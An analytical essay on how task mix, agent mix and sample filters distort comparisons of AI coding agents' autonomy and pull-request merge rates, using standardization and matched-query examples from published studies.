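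The study of Claude Code sessions also leaves out most programmatic use, including "headless" runs, in which someone starts Claude Code with a single command. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. If users turn their most routine sessions into scripts, the remaining interactive sessions could need more supervision on average even as people supervise less overall.

### Separating the two with a fixed mix

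Direct standardization can separate changes in the task mix from changes in how people handle each category of task, if the analyst weights every month's rates by the same standard mix. The standardized rate then changes only when the rates within task categories change. The rest of any change in the crude rate is the composition effect, which comes from the shift in task mix.

The example below uses the real shares of work in Claude Code for October and April, with invented autonomy rates that rise by 4 points for every kind of work:

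| | Share in October | Share in April | Rate in October | Rate in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 33% | 19% | 60% | 64% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | 80% | 84% |
| Everything else | 53% | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| Crude rate | | | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| Rate with October's mix | | | 68.1% | 72.1% |

The crude rate rises by 6.1 points, of which 2.1 come from the change in task mix. If the rates for fixing and operating were swapped, the same change in mix would subtract 2.1 points, and the crude rate would rise by 1.9. Different measures of autonomy can rank tasks in opposite orders, as they do for simple and complex tasks, so each measure needs its own fixed-mix series.

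An analyst could also hold the task mix constant when measuring the longest turns. The analyst would weight each turn by its task's standard share divided by that task's actual share that month, then find the turn length above which 0.1% of the total weight lies. This would show whether the 99.9th percentile would still have fallen after January if the task mix had not changed.

The regression on expertise contains something close to a fixed-mix series. Because it controls for the month, it estimates how actions per prompt changed over time in otherwise similar sessions. But it also holds the model family constant, and better models are one of the main reasons autonomy might rise. A series about autonomy in practice would be better if it controlled for the tasks but not for the model family.

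Most importantly, a fixed-mix series needs an autonomy rate for every kind of task in every period, as well as the task shares. Tasks should also be grouped by size or complexity, since the average "fixing" session became a bigger job. Every period needs the same list of tasks and the same classifier. For example, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai use in August 2025 and 35% in February 2026, but the two figures use different editions of the occupational codes, so their apparent conflict with the reported 18% fall may not be real. The safest approach is to keep the old transcripts, or a sample of them, and classify them again whenever the method changes.

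Tasks that appear in only one period are another problem, because they have no earlier rate to compare with. They seem to be rare on Claude.ai, where almost all tasks in the February 2026 sample had appeared in at least one previous sample. A series should also cover every product the work might move to, and count a job the same way in each one.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced monthly figures, with separate results for the API and for chat and Cowork together. Monthly data should make seasonal changes easier to spot. For instance, school holidays caused part of the fall in coursework, which was 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and 5 points where term was under way.

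Outside researchers could also ask for the missing tables. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregate results. SWE-chat's individual sessions are already public, so anyone could calculate a fixed-mix series for its developers. They would first need to improve the labels, because almost a third of the prompts are labeled "other".

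Even a perfect fixed-mix series can't separate changes in people's habits from changes in the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a new default for the Pro, Max and Team plans that lets Claude work on its own for longer. This could cause a jump in measures based on how often people approve actions, and the whole jump would appear as a within-task effect. If other plans kept their old default, comparing users on the two groups of plans, task by task, would give some idea of how much the new setting contributed.

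## Pull requests from five coding agents, compared by type of task

Companies rarely publish autonomy rates for each type of task, so the fixed-mix example for Claude Code used invented ones. Merge rates are easier to find. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, which its maintainers can merge or reject. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone can see the outcome. Researchers have published merge rates for competing agents by type of task, which is enough for direct standardization on real data.

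Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset introduced by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They searched GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as branch names starting with "codex/", and used a language model to label pull requests by type of task, based on their titles and descriptions. Their 2026 paper, *AIDev*, describes a larger version with 932,791 pull requests up to August 1, 2025. A curated subset contains 33,596 of these, from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The five agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. All of them have changed since, so these results are a poor guide to which is best now.

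### A merge is an outcome

The merge rate measures outcome, not autonomy. A developer might rewrite half of an agent's pull request before merging it.

Rejection isn't always the agent's fault either. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests. Of these, 228 closed without a meaningful response from a person, and another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests.

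Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. When they compared agents with people only within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. The raw odds ratio is 1.59, so the mix of repositories barely affects this comparison.

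### Merge rates by type of task

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, selected 7,156 closed pull requests from the curated subset. Each came from a repository with a permissive licence and had at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. Codex had the highest merge rate (77.9%), followed by Cursor (74.5%), Claude Code (71.9%), Copilot (68.0%) and Devin (61.6%).

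Merge rates by type of task ranged from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for chores (routine maintenance), with documentation at 82.1%. The agents also had different task mixes. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests and 22.3% of Claude Code's, while new features made up 29.2% of Copilot's and 52.5% of Claude Code's. Pinna and colleagues therefore warned that overall rates could be misleading and compared the agents separately on each type of task.

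Five agents make ten pairs, which would give 90 comparisons over nine types of task. The study excluded those in which either agent had fewer than 10 pull requests, leaving 64. With that many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so the study used a threshold of p < 0.00078 instead of 0.05. Six comparisons met it, five for bug fixes and one for features. Among bug fixes, 83.0% of Codex's pull requests were merged, compared with 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. The other 58 comparisons don't show that the agents were equally good, because many of the samples were small.

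Devin had 64.7% of its test pull requests merged, against 59.6% for Codex, although it trailed Codex by 16 points overall. Codex was well ahead on fixes and features, so this isn't a Simpson's reversal. Devin's lead on tests wasn't statistically significant, and in the full subset Codex led on tests by 84% to 50%.

### Standardizing the merge rates

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, published the number of pull requests and the merge rate for every agent and type of task in the full subset. The agents' task mixes were:

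| | Features | Fixes | Documentation | Tests | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 46% | 20% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Cursor | 40% | 27% | 13% | 2% | 17% |
| Claude Code | 54% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 12% |
| Devin | 39% | 26% | 13% | 2% | 19% |
| Copilot | 33% | 40% | 9% | 3% | 14% |

Li and colleagues suggest that Copilot gets so many fixes because it is closely integrated with GitHub's issue tracker, where people report bugs.

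The combined task mix of all five agents is a natural standard. The next table applies it to the merge rates from Rahman and colleagues, leaving out 47 pull requests of two rare types. A dagger marks rates based on fewer than 20 pull requests. The crude rates are the exact figures from Ehsani and colleagues.

| | Standard mix | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
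| Features | 43.1% | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Fixes | 24.2% | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Documentation | 11.6% | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| Tests | 7.0% | 84% | 62% | 50%† | 50% | 37% |
| Refactoring | 6.8% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 57% | 48% |
| Chores | 2.7% | 84% | 74% | 71%† | 57% | 44% |
| Build settings | 1.9% | 87% | 57% | 88%† | 58% | 50% |
| Automated checks | 1.2% | 86% | 94%† | 80%† | 61% | 63% |
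| Performance | 1.0% | 68% | 46% | 67%† | 35% | 27% |
| Code style | 0.6% | 85% | 72%† | none | 68% | 40%† |
| **Crude rate** | | **82.6%** | **65.2%** | **59.0%** | **53.8%** | **43.0%** |
| **Standardized rate** | | **82.8%** | **64.7%** | **59.5%** | **53.4%** | **42.8%** |

Standardizing changes no agent's rate by more than about half a point, and the ranking stays the same. Some of the changes come only from rounding, such as Codex's apparent gain of 0.2 points. Weighting the same rounded rates by Codex's own task mix also gives 82.8%. Claude Code has no style pull requests, so its standardized rate spreads the 0.6% weight for style over the other types.

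Most of the sparse cells have little weight, so they add little error to the standardized rates. The exception is tests, where Claude Code has only six pull requests. Those six account for almost a third of the variance of Claude Code's standardized rate, which has a standard error of 2.6 points if pull requests are independent.

Rahman and colleagues also report a simple average over the types of task, which amounts to a standard mix with equal weights. This raises Claude Code from 59% to 66%, almost level with Cursor's 67%. But Claude Code's three performance pull requests now get a ninth of the total weight. Two of them were merged. If the third had been merged too, the average would have risen by 3.7 points and the crude rate by 0.2. The standard error of the equal-weights average is about 5 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

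### Why the adjustment changes so little

Large differences in merge rate between types of task have little effect on a comparison of agents unless the agents differ in how much they do of the types with unusually high or low rates. The five agents differ mostly in their shares of features and fixes, which had almost identical merge rates in the data from Pinna and colleagues (66.1% and 66.0%). At those rates, moving a fifth of an agent's work from fixes to features would raise its overall rate by 0.02 percentage points. Chores and performance work have the most extreme rates, but together they make up less than 4% of the standard mix.

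For example, about 22% of the work would have to change type to turn Codex's task mix into Copilot's, and Codex's rates span 24 points. By the limit in the first section, the mix can explain at most about 5 points of the 40-point gap between them. By Kitagawa's formulas, the actual composition effect is about a tenth of a point, in Copilot's favor. Codex's lowest rate (68%, on performance) is above Copilot's highest (63%, on automated checks), so no pair of mixes of these ten types could put Copilot ahead.

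Devin is more sensitive to the task mix because it is much worse at fixes than at features. If it had Copilot's mix, its rate would be 51.3%, more than 2 points below its crude rate. Even so, the mix accounts for only about 1.4 points of Devin's 10.7-point lead over Copilot.

Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in whether a pull request is merged, because the 29-point range between types exceeds the differences between agents on most types. In the full subset, however, the agents differ by about 40 points on both features and fixes.

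The same table shows a clearer composition effect if we compare types of task instead of agents. Across all five agents, about 71% of features were merged, compared with 65% of fixes, and Ehsani and colleagues list fixes among the least successful types. Yet four of the five agents did at least as well on fixes as on features. The pooled rate for features is higher mainly because Codex, which gets most of its work merged, produced 69% of the features but only 54% of the fixes. If we weight each agent's two rates by its total pull requests, the overall rate is 69.5% for both types. An agent's own rates are therefore a better guide to whether to give it bug fixes, especially if the agent is Devin.

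### Devin's improvement over time

Devin was the only agent whose merge rate rose steadily in the study by Pinna and colleagues. The rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from roughly 60% to 80%, with large swings from week to week. Over the same period, the share of Devin's work that involved features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Pinna and colleagues argue that features are harder, so the trend may understate how much Devin improved.

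That depends on what the features replaced. If they replaced documentation, the average merge rates for those types imply that the change in mix lowered Devin's overall rate by about 1.6 points (9.8% of the 16-point gap). If they replaced fixes, the change probably helped, since Devin's features were merged more often than its fixes in the full subset (54% against 43%). A 9.8% shift would then have added about 1.1 points. Either effect is small beside a rise of about 20 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, possibly better models, more skilled users or a different set of repositories.

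The change in mix matters more for Claude Code. Its share of features rose by 18.4 percentage points, while its share of documentation fell by 23.0. At its merge rates for the whole period (72.6% for features and 92.3% for documentation), shifting 18.4% of its pull requests from documentation to features would lower its overall merge rate by 3.6 points. However, the shares are uncertain because the sample has only 139 pull requests.

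The comparison also puts Devin at a disadvantage because its data begin in December 2024 and include its weakest months, while Codex and Copilot enter the filtered sample only in May 2025. When Pinna and colleagues used only the 11 weeks that all five agents had in common, Devin's rate rose to 68.0%, the same as Copilot's.

### Filters that change the ranking

Copilot leads Devin by 68.0% to 61.6% in the filtered sample but trails it in the full subset. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, give each agent's merge rates with and without a co-author named in the commits, and the weighted averages are

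Copilot: 0.894 × 47.4% + 0.106 × 6.2% = 43.0%

Devin: 0.959 × 55.1% + 0.041 × 21.6% = 53.7%

Differences in task mix can't explain this reversal, because the ranking also changes within a type of task. On fixes, Devin and Copilot are almost level in the full subset (43% and 42%), while Copilot is significantly ahead in the filtered sample.

One reason is that the full subset counts open pull requests as not merged, while the filtered sample leaves them out. In the first version of AIDev, which ends in June 2025, the subset of repositories with at least 500 stars shows that maintainers had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32.1%, leaving almost 30% open. For Devin, the figures were 48.9% and 48.4%, with under 3% open. Among closed pull requests alone, Copilot had the higher merge rate, about 54% compared with Devin's 50%. Many of Copilot's open pull requests may have been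 unfinished or too recent for a decision. Yu and colleagues found that over half of Copilot's 528 pull requests without a named co-author were marked as work in progress.

Requiring a review or comment has an even larger effect on Codex. According to Rahman and colleagues, 98.2% of its pull requests received no review comments. Together, the filters kept 9% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 44% of Copilot's and 47% of Devin's. The filters probably removed many changes that a developer had merged without discussion, which would explain why Codex's merge rate for tests is 84% in the full subset but under 60% in the filtered sample.

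The overall merge rate for all agents varies just as much between samples:

| Sample | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full curated subset | 33,596 | 71.5% |
| Closed only | 31,268 | 76.8% |
| Closed, at least 500 stars | 11,048 | 61.3% |
| Closed, permissive licence, reviewed or commented on | 7,156 | 69.3% |

The second row comes from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) and the third from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Part of the drop to 61.3% reflects a different mix of agents rather than of tasks. Codex accounts for 75% of merged pull requests in the full subset but, by the counts in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 42% in the more popular repositories.

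The right sample depends on the purpose. A maintainer who wants to know how many pull requests will pile up should count the open ones. Excluding drafts and pull requests that are still waiting is better for judging how reviewers respond to finished work. As with a standard mix, an analyst should choose the filter before seeing which agent it favors.

### The mix of repositories

Some projects merge pull requests more readily than others, so an agent's merge rate also depends on which projects people use it in. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied about 9,400 closed pull requests from agents in popular Python repositories. They fitted a regression that accounts for each repository's own tendency to merge, then used it to predict each agent's merge rate in an average repository.

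| | Crude rate | Rate in an average repository |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The adjustment changes the agents' rates by 5 to 17 points and puts Claude Code ahead of Codex. Claude Code's lead isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), and neither is Cursor's over Copilot, so the new ranking is uncertain.

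These changes aren't purely composition effects, because the crude rate and the prediction measure different things. The crude rate gives every pull request equal weight, so a repository that merges thousands of Codex's pull requests can dominate Codex's rate. The prediction is for an average repository, regardless of how many pull requests it has. A team choosing an agent for one project may care more about the prediction.

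A newer version of AIDev also suggests that the repository matters more than the type of task for predicting whether a pull request is merged. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, trained a model to predict which of 71,677 pull requests up to October 2025 were merged. They then scrambled one characteristic at a time and measured the change in the model's chance of ranking a randomly chosen merged pull request above an unmerged one. Scrambling the repository's earlier activity lowered this chance by 7.1 percentage points, while scrambling the type of task lowered it by 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to task type, because this version of the dataset lacks the original labels. Yu and colleagues had to work out the types from the pull requests' titles, and almost 30% of the pull requests ended up as "other".

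## Human co-authorship and the merging of agents' pull requests

Adjusting for the type of task barely changed the five agents' merge rates. The same pull requests contain a large Simpson's reversal, but it comes from the mix of agents.

Yu and colleagues asked whether maintainers merge more of an agent's work when a person has taken part in it. A pull request consists of one or more commits (saved sets of changes), and the message attached to a commit can include a tag that names a co-author. The study treated a request as collaborative if at least one commit had this tag and as purely autonomous if none did. Of the 33,596 requests in AIDev's curated subset, maintainers merged 53.8% of those with a tag and 79.8% of those without. Human help seems to make maintainers less likely to accept an agent's work. But the results for each agent look quite different:

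| | Share of all requests | Requests with a tag | Merge rate with a tag | Merge rate without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |
| **All** | **100%** | **32.0%** | **53.8%** | **79.8%** | **−26.0** |

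Tagged requests were merged more often for four of the five agents, although only the gaps for Copilot and Devin are statistically significant. Codex's tagged requests were merged less often, but there are fewer than 300 of them, and the confidence interval for the gap includes zero.

### How Codex produces the reversal

Codex supplied most of the data and almost never adds a tag. It therefore accounts for 94.3% of the untagged requests but only 2.5% of the tagged ones. Combining the other four agents gives

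untagged: 0.943 × 82.6% (Codex) + 0.057 × 32.8% (the others) = 79.8%

tagged: 0.025 × 78.3% (Codex) + 0.975 × 53.2% (the others) = 53.8%

The overall comparison is mostly between Codex's untagged requests and other agents' tagged ones. Without Codex, the merge rate is 20 points higher for tagged requests than for untagged ones. In a Kitagawa decomposition by agent, differences in the mix of agents lower the merge rate of tagged requests relative to untagged ones by 40.5 points, while differences within agents raise it by 14.5 points.

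This is a real reversal in a comparison of autonomous with assisted work, where the hidden variable is which agent did the work and the outcome is merging. It is not a task-mix reversal between two products' autonomy rates. The limit from the first section shows why the mix of agents has so much more effect here than the mix of tasks did. Matching one group's mix of agents to the other's would mean changing the agent for 92% of the requests, and the agents' merge rates for untagged requests span 76 points. For the task mixes of Codex and Copilot, the corresponding figures were 22% and 24 points.

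Direct standardization doesn't give one trustworthy number, because the result depends on which mix of agents is used as the standard. Tagged requests have a merge rate about 8 points higher than untagged ones under the mix in the whole dataset, about 32 points higher under the mix among tagged requests, and about 3 points lower under the mix among untagged requests, which is nearly all Codex. It is better to report each agent separately.

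Giving every agent the same number of requests doesn't solve the problem either. In their follow-up with 71,677 requests, Yu and colleagues found the same reversal, with merge rates of 55.6% for tagged requests and 77.5% for untagged ones. Removing Codex again put tagged requests ahead, by 23.7 points. When they gave all six agents equal shares, tagged requests still trailed by 10.0 points, although averaging the six agents' individual gaps puts them 10.0 points ahead. Codex and the sixth agent, Google's Jules, rarely add tags, so even with equal shares they supply almost 80% of the untagged requests. For a fair comparison, the tagged and untagged groups need the same mix of agents.

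### What a co-author tag records

The co-author tag is also a poor sign of collaboration. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot's commits list the person who assigned the task as co-author, so a developer who assigns a bug to Copilot and never looks at it again would still count as a collaborator.

For Devin, the tag depends on a setting. According to Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration*, users can choose whether a commit shows their own name, Devin's or both, and a company can impose one choice on everybody. Codex's commits appear under the developer's login, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of them carry any marker of the agent. Claude Code and Codex often name themselves as the co-author, so some of their tags don't refer to a person. When Yu and colleagues counted only tags with a human email address,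 Claude Code's gap grew from 5.1 to 33.8 points, but the larger figure is based on only 47 pull requests.

### A pooled rate that describes one agent

Even as a rough measure of autonomy, the share of requests without a tag depends heavily on whether Codex is included. Of all 33,596 requests, 68% have no tag, which would suggest that agents mostly work alone, but the figure is 11% without Codex. The rate is 99% for Codex and ranges from 4% for Devin to 30% for Cursor among the other agents, so 68% doesn't describe any of them. The overall rate is close to Codex's share of the data because Codex supplied nearly all the untagged requests.

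A pooled rate like this can also produce a false trend in autonomy. In the larger dataset, which runs to October 2025 instead of July, the share of requests with no tag is 13 points lower, at 55%. It fell because Codex's share of the requests dropped from 65% to 50%. Among the other agents, the share without a tag hardly changed, at about 11.5%.

Better measures of human involvement have the same weakness. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, researchers read 364 merged requests and looked for cases where a reviewer had added commits or given feedback that the agent acted on. They found such involvement in 15.4% of the requests. The rate was 59.2% for Copilot, 23.4% for Devin and 0.6% for Codex, which supplied almost half of the sample. Without Codex, the overall rate would have been 28%.

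The choice of repositories matters too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of agents' requests in the curated subset. In repositories that also had requests from people in the dataset, the figure was only 28.9%. Some of the difference may again be due to Codex, which has a smaller share of merged requests in the more popular repositories. Within the shared repositories, people took a visible part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of other people's, so the low overall rate of human review says little about how maintainers treat agents in particular. (A maintainer can also read a request and approve it without leaving a comment.)

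Even a single project's overall merge rate can be misleading if the project uses more than one agent. Yu and colleagues estimated that merge rates fell by 12.1 points after a repository adopted a second agent. The second agent may have had more of its pull requests rejected, which would lower the average even if the first agent's results stayed the same. Tracking the first agent's merge rate separately would show whether this explains the drop.

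### Comparisons within repositories

Stratifying by agent reverses the comparison, but Copilot's 41-point gap doesn't show that a human co-author helps, because the tagged requests may come from projects that merge more readily. Yu and colleagues therefore compared tagged and untagged requests by the same agent in the same repository.

Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 (p = 0.73). This makes sense if the tag is mostly a setting. A team that turns it off has no tagged pull requests, and if that team also merges less, the difference between teams will look like an effect of the tag. The gaps for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were also small and not statistically significant. Copilot's gap was still 36.2 points, and leaving out any of its three biggest repositories barely changed it.

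However, most of Copilot's untagged requests are barely started. The median untagged request has one commit, compared with four for tagged ones. Excluding the many drafts marked as work in progress raises the merge rate for untagged requests from 6.2% to 13.3%.

This is made worse by counting a request as collaborative if even one of its commits is tagged. If half of all commits were tagged at random, 50% of single-commit requests would count as collaborative, compared with 94% of four-commit requests. Longer requests would look more collaborative even if people were no more involved in them.

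Controlling for the number of commits reduced Copilot's gap within repositories from 36.2 points to 24.4. Among pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points (p = 0.59), but that comparison had only 38 untagged requests and could easily have missed a real difference of less than about 22 points. The larger dataset gives a gap of −1.1 points (p = 0.78), which makes a benefit of more than about 7 points unlikely.

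These controls could also remove a real benefit. If a reviewer's comments lead Copilot to add three commits and finish the job, the extra commits are part of how the reviewer helped. The multi-commit comparison can only show whether the tag matters among requests that already have more than one commit.

### Small and large jobs in the same stratum

The "Copilot" stratum is too broad because it contains both abandoned drafts and finished work, in different proportions for the tagged and untagged groups. Epidemiologists use the term "residual confounding" for the distortion that remains after an incomplete adjustment. *The Problem of Confounding*, a review of research on drug use in pregnancy, uses the mother's age as an example. Five-year age bands are usually narrow enough, but the risk of Down syndrome rises so steeply at older ages that researchers may need one-year bands. Fitting a straight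 line can also underestimate the effect of age.

Something similar probably happened with Copilot's commits. The regression assumed that the chance of merging rises or falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of commits. If the chance instead jumps between the first commit and the second, a straight line will miss much of that jump. This would explain why the regression left a gap of 24.4 points, while dropping the single-commit requests left a gap of 4.8.

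A single type of task can also include very different changes. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 32,611 refactoring operations by agents in Java projects. About 28% changed only the inside of a block of code, for example by renaming a variable, while 52% changed elements that other code may rely on, for example by moving a class. Some commits were also far larger than others. Of the 136 that moved classes, five contained almost a third of all the class moves.

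Suppose two agents are equally autonomous, each finishing 80% of small refactors and 20% of large ones without intervention. Small refactors make up three quarters of the first agent's refactors and one quarter of the second's, so their overall autonomy rates for refactors are 65% and 35%. Standardizing by task type doesn't remove this 30-point gap, because it treats all refactors as one type.

Dividing refactors into small and large would remove the gap in this example, but real jobs also vary in size within those categories. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes cutting a continuous variable into categories as an extreme form of measurement error. If "large" means more than ten files, and one agent's large jobs average 15 files while another's average 80, the second agent will seem particularly weak on large jobs even if both agents do equally well on jobs of the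 same size.

Size probably also matters for merging, since Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged requests tend to change more code and touch more files. The first co-authorship study controlled for neither size nor type of task. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues weighted the tagged and untagged requests to make them similar in agent, type of task, size, number of commits and the repository's earlier activity. They also dropped requests that were almost certain to have a tag or almost certain not to. Depending on how many they dropped, the remaining gap was −1.3, +1.1 or +1.7 points, and each confidence interval included zero. Even when they dropped the fewest, only about half of the requests remained, because the agent alone is often enough to predict whether a request has a tag.

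### Author and committer records

Another record suggests that human involvement does go with more merging. Each commit lists an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who applied it. Yu and colleagues grouped the requests by whether these names belonged to people or bots:

| Author | Committer | Requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23,200 | 82.0% |
| Bot | Person | 336 | 64.3% |
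| Bot | Bot | 10,028 | 47.6% |

This pattern also holds under the control that reduced Copilot's gap. Requests with human names in both roles had merge rates 25 to 49 percentage points higher than those with only bot names, both among requests with similar numbers of commits and among requests from the same agent.

Codex explains only a small part of the gap in merge rates between requests under human names and those under bot names. Its work appears under developers' own logins. In the larger dataset, 35,498 of its requests have human names and only 10 have bot names, so it supplies three quarters of the supposedly human group. Removing it reduces the gap from 39 points to about 33. Adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the repository's earlier activity barely reduces the gap. Yu and colleagues estimate that, for the other five agents, changing a random 30% of requests from bot names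 to human names would be associated with a merge rate 9.6 points higher, which implies a gap of about 32 points between all-bot and all-human names.

Neither the mix of agents nor the broad types of task can therefore explain this result, but selection might. Developers may add their own commits mainly to pull requests they already intend to merge, and the dataset has no commit times to show whether the commits or the decision came first. The names also depend partly on settings, as Devin's do, so they may identify teams that use agents in a particular way.

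Yu and colleagues warn that nobody has checked these labels by hand and that they don't measure human effort. *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out that a human account doesn't prove that someone wrote the code without AI. It also cites research showing that people more often guide agents or enforce a project's conventions than edit the code themselves. A reviewer who writes ten comments and lets the agent make every change may not appear as an author or committer.

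## Perplexity's Search and Computer on the same queries

Labels such as "refactor" cover jobs of very different sizes, so adjusting for them removes only part of the difference in tasks. Another approach is to compare two products on the same request. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with two products from the AI search company Perplexity. Search answers questions with a cited summary of what it finds. Computer, released in February 2026, is an agent that can browse websites, run code, create files and hand parts of a job to other agents. When people gave both products nearly identical opening queries, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds.

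Three of the four authors work for Perplexity, which supplied the data and sells both products. The lead author, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard Business School. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* criticizes this conflict of interest but calls the matching design sound.

### How the matching works

Yang and colleagues sampled 100,000 people who had used both products between February 27 and May 27, 2026. They collected the first message of each person's Computer sessions and of up to 100 recent Search sessions, then converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They paired each Computer query with the same person's most similar Search query, used no query twice, and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Queries this similar differ in little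 more than punctuation and spacing. The researchers then randomly selected 10,000 of these pairs, which came from 8,357 people.

The comparison also includes only Computer sessions that used at least one tool for carrying out work, such as running code or creating a file, because the others work much like Search. The 26-minute average therefore leaves out queries that Computer answered without these tools. If 30% of the queries got a one-minute answer that way, including them would lower Computer's average to 18.5 minutes, which is still more than 30 times as long as Search's.

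### What counts as autonomous work

For Computer, the study measures the time from when a user submits each message to the end of the model's last response to it, adds these times up over the session, and caps the total at three hours. For Search, it measures the time from when the server receives a query until it finishes the answer. A few very long sessions raise Computer's average, but the medians are also far apart, at 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search.

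Running time, like the length of Claude Code's turns, depends on a system's speed as well as its autonomy. Yang and colleagues don't say whether it includes the time Computer spends waiting for somebody to approve an action. But Computer often works on several things at once, so running time understates how much work it does.

The share of sessions without human involvement would reverse the ranking and put Search ahead of Computer. Computer paused to ask the user for something, most often approval, in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. Search rarely needs approval because it rarely takes actions that require it. Task mix can't explain why the two measures rank the products differently, since the opening requests are the same.

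Users stopped the product partway through in 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust Computer to finish, although some users may not have stopped it because they weren't watching.

Part of the 48-fold gap in running time comes from longer conversations. People sent an average of 5.3 queries per session to Computer and 2.8 to Search, so the gap in running time per query is 25-fold. Only the opening query is the same in each pair, and later queries can depend on the responses people received. In a sample of 1,000 pairs with follow-ups to both products, requests to add something to the work made up 14.2% of follow-ups with Computer and 12.5% with Search.

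The study also reports that Computer cuts the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, but these figures rest largely on assumptions. The 36 minutes are 26 minutes of running time plus 10 that the researchers allowed for writing the prompt and checking the result. They calculated the 269 by assigning a manual time to each action Computer took, such as 5 minutes for a terminal command and 15 for writing a new file. They also measured quality indirectly, from users' next messages, which showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. PPC Land points out that this measure counts a user who accepts a polished but flawed report as satisfied.

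### Matching compared with standardization

Each pair consists of one Search session and one Computer session in which the same person made nearly the same request. The two groups of sessions therefore start with the same task mix, without anyone having to define categories such as "large refactor." Matching also holds the user constant. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with chat and Cowork adjusted for output type but did not hold the user constant.

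The main weakness of matching is that it leaves out tasks that people bring to only one product. (Standardization has the same problem when one product has no sessions in a stratum.) Yang, in a summary also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes the estimates as "local" to requests with a close match. Suppose an agent leads a chat product by 5 points on quick edits and 30 points on large refactors. If 90% of the matched requests are quick edits and the rest are large refactors, the matched lead is 7.5 points. With 20% quick edits and 80% large refactors, it would be 25 points.

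By broad subject, the matched requests look fairly typical of Computer's work. Finance makes up 10.0% of the pairs and 10.8% of a random sample of all Computer queries, while health makes up 6.5% of the pairs and 6.8% of the sample. The ratio of running times ranges from 26 for science to 75 for local information, so reweighting the subjects could not bring the overall ratio below 26. The unmatched requests probably differ from the matched ones more in difficulty than in subject.

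Yang and colleagues expect Computer's advantage to be larger on unmatched requests, since these tend to be more complex. In the matched sample, the estimated time saved grows with the number of actions Computer takes. But the researchers calculated the manual time by adding up those same actions, so their method nearly guarantees this result. They found the same pattern when a language model estimated the manual time from the query alone, which is better evidence.

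Requests with identical wording can still be different tasks. "Fix the failing test" could take anywhere from a minute to a day. Also, if people often turn to Computer after a disappointing answer from Search, the pairs will contain too many requests that Search handles badly. Splitting the pairs by which product came first would help show whether this happens.

### When the product changes the task mix

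Yang and colleagues argue that agents also lead people to attempt work they would not otherwise have tried. Their model treats a task as a series of steps. A chat product is cheap to start using but expensive per step, because the user has to carry out each step. An agent costs more to start, because the user has to specify the job and check the result, but each step is cheap. In their numerical example, chat costs 1 unit plus 17 per step, an agent costs 18 units plus 1 per step, and a person has 87 units to spend:

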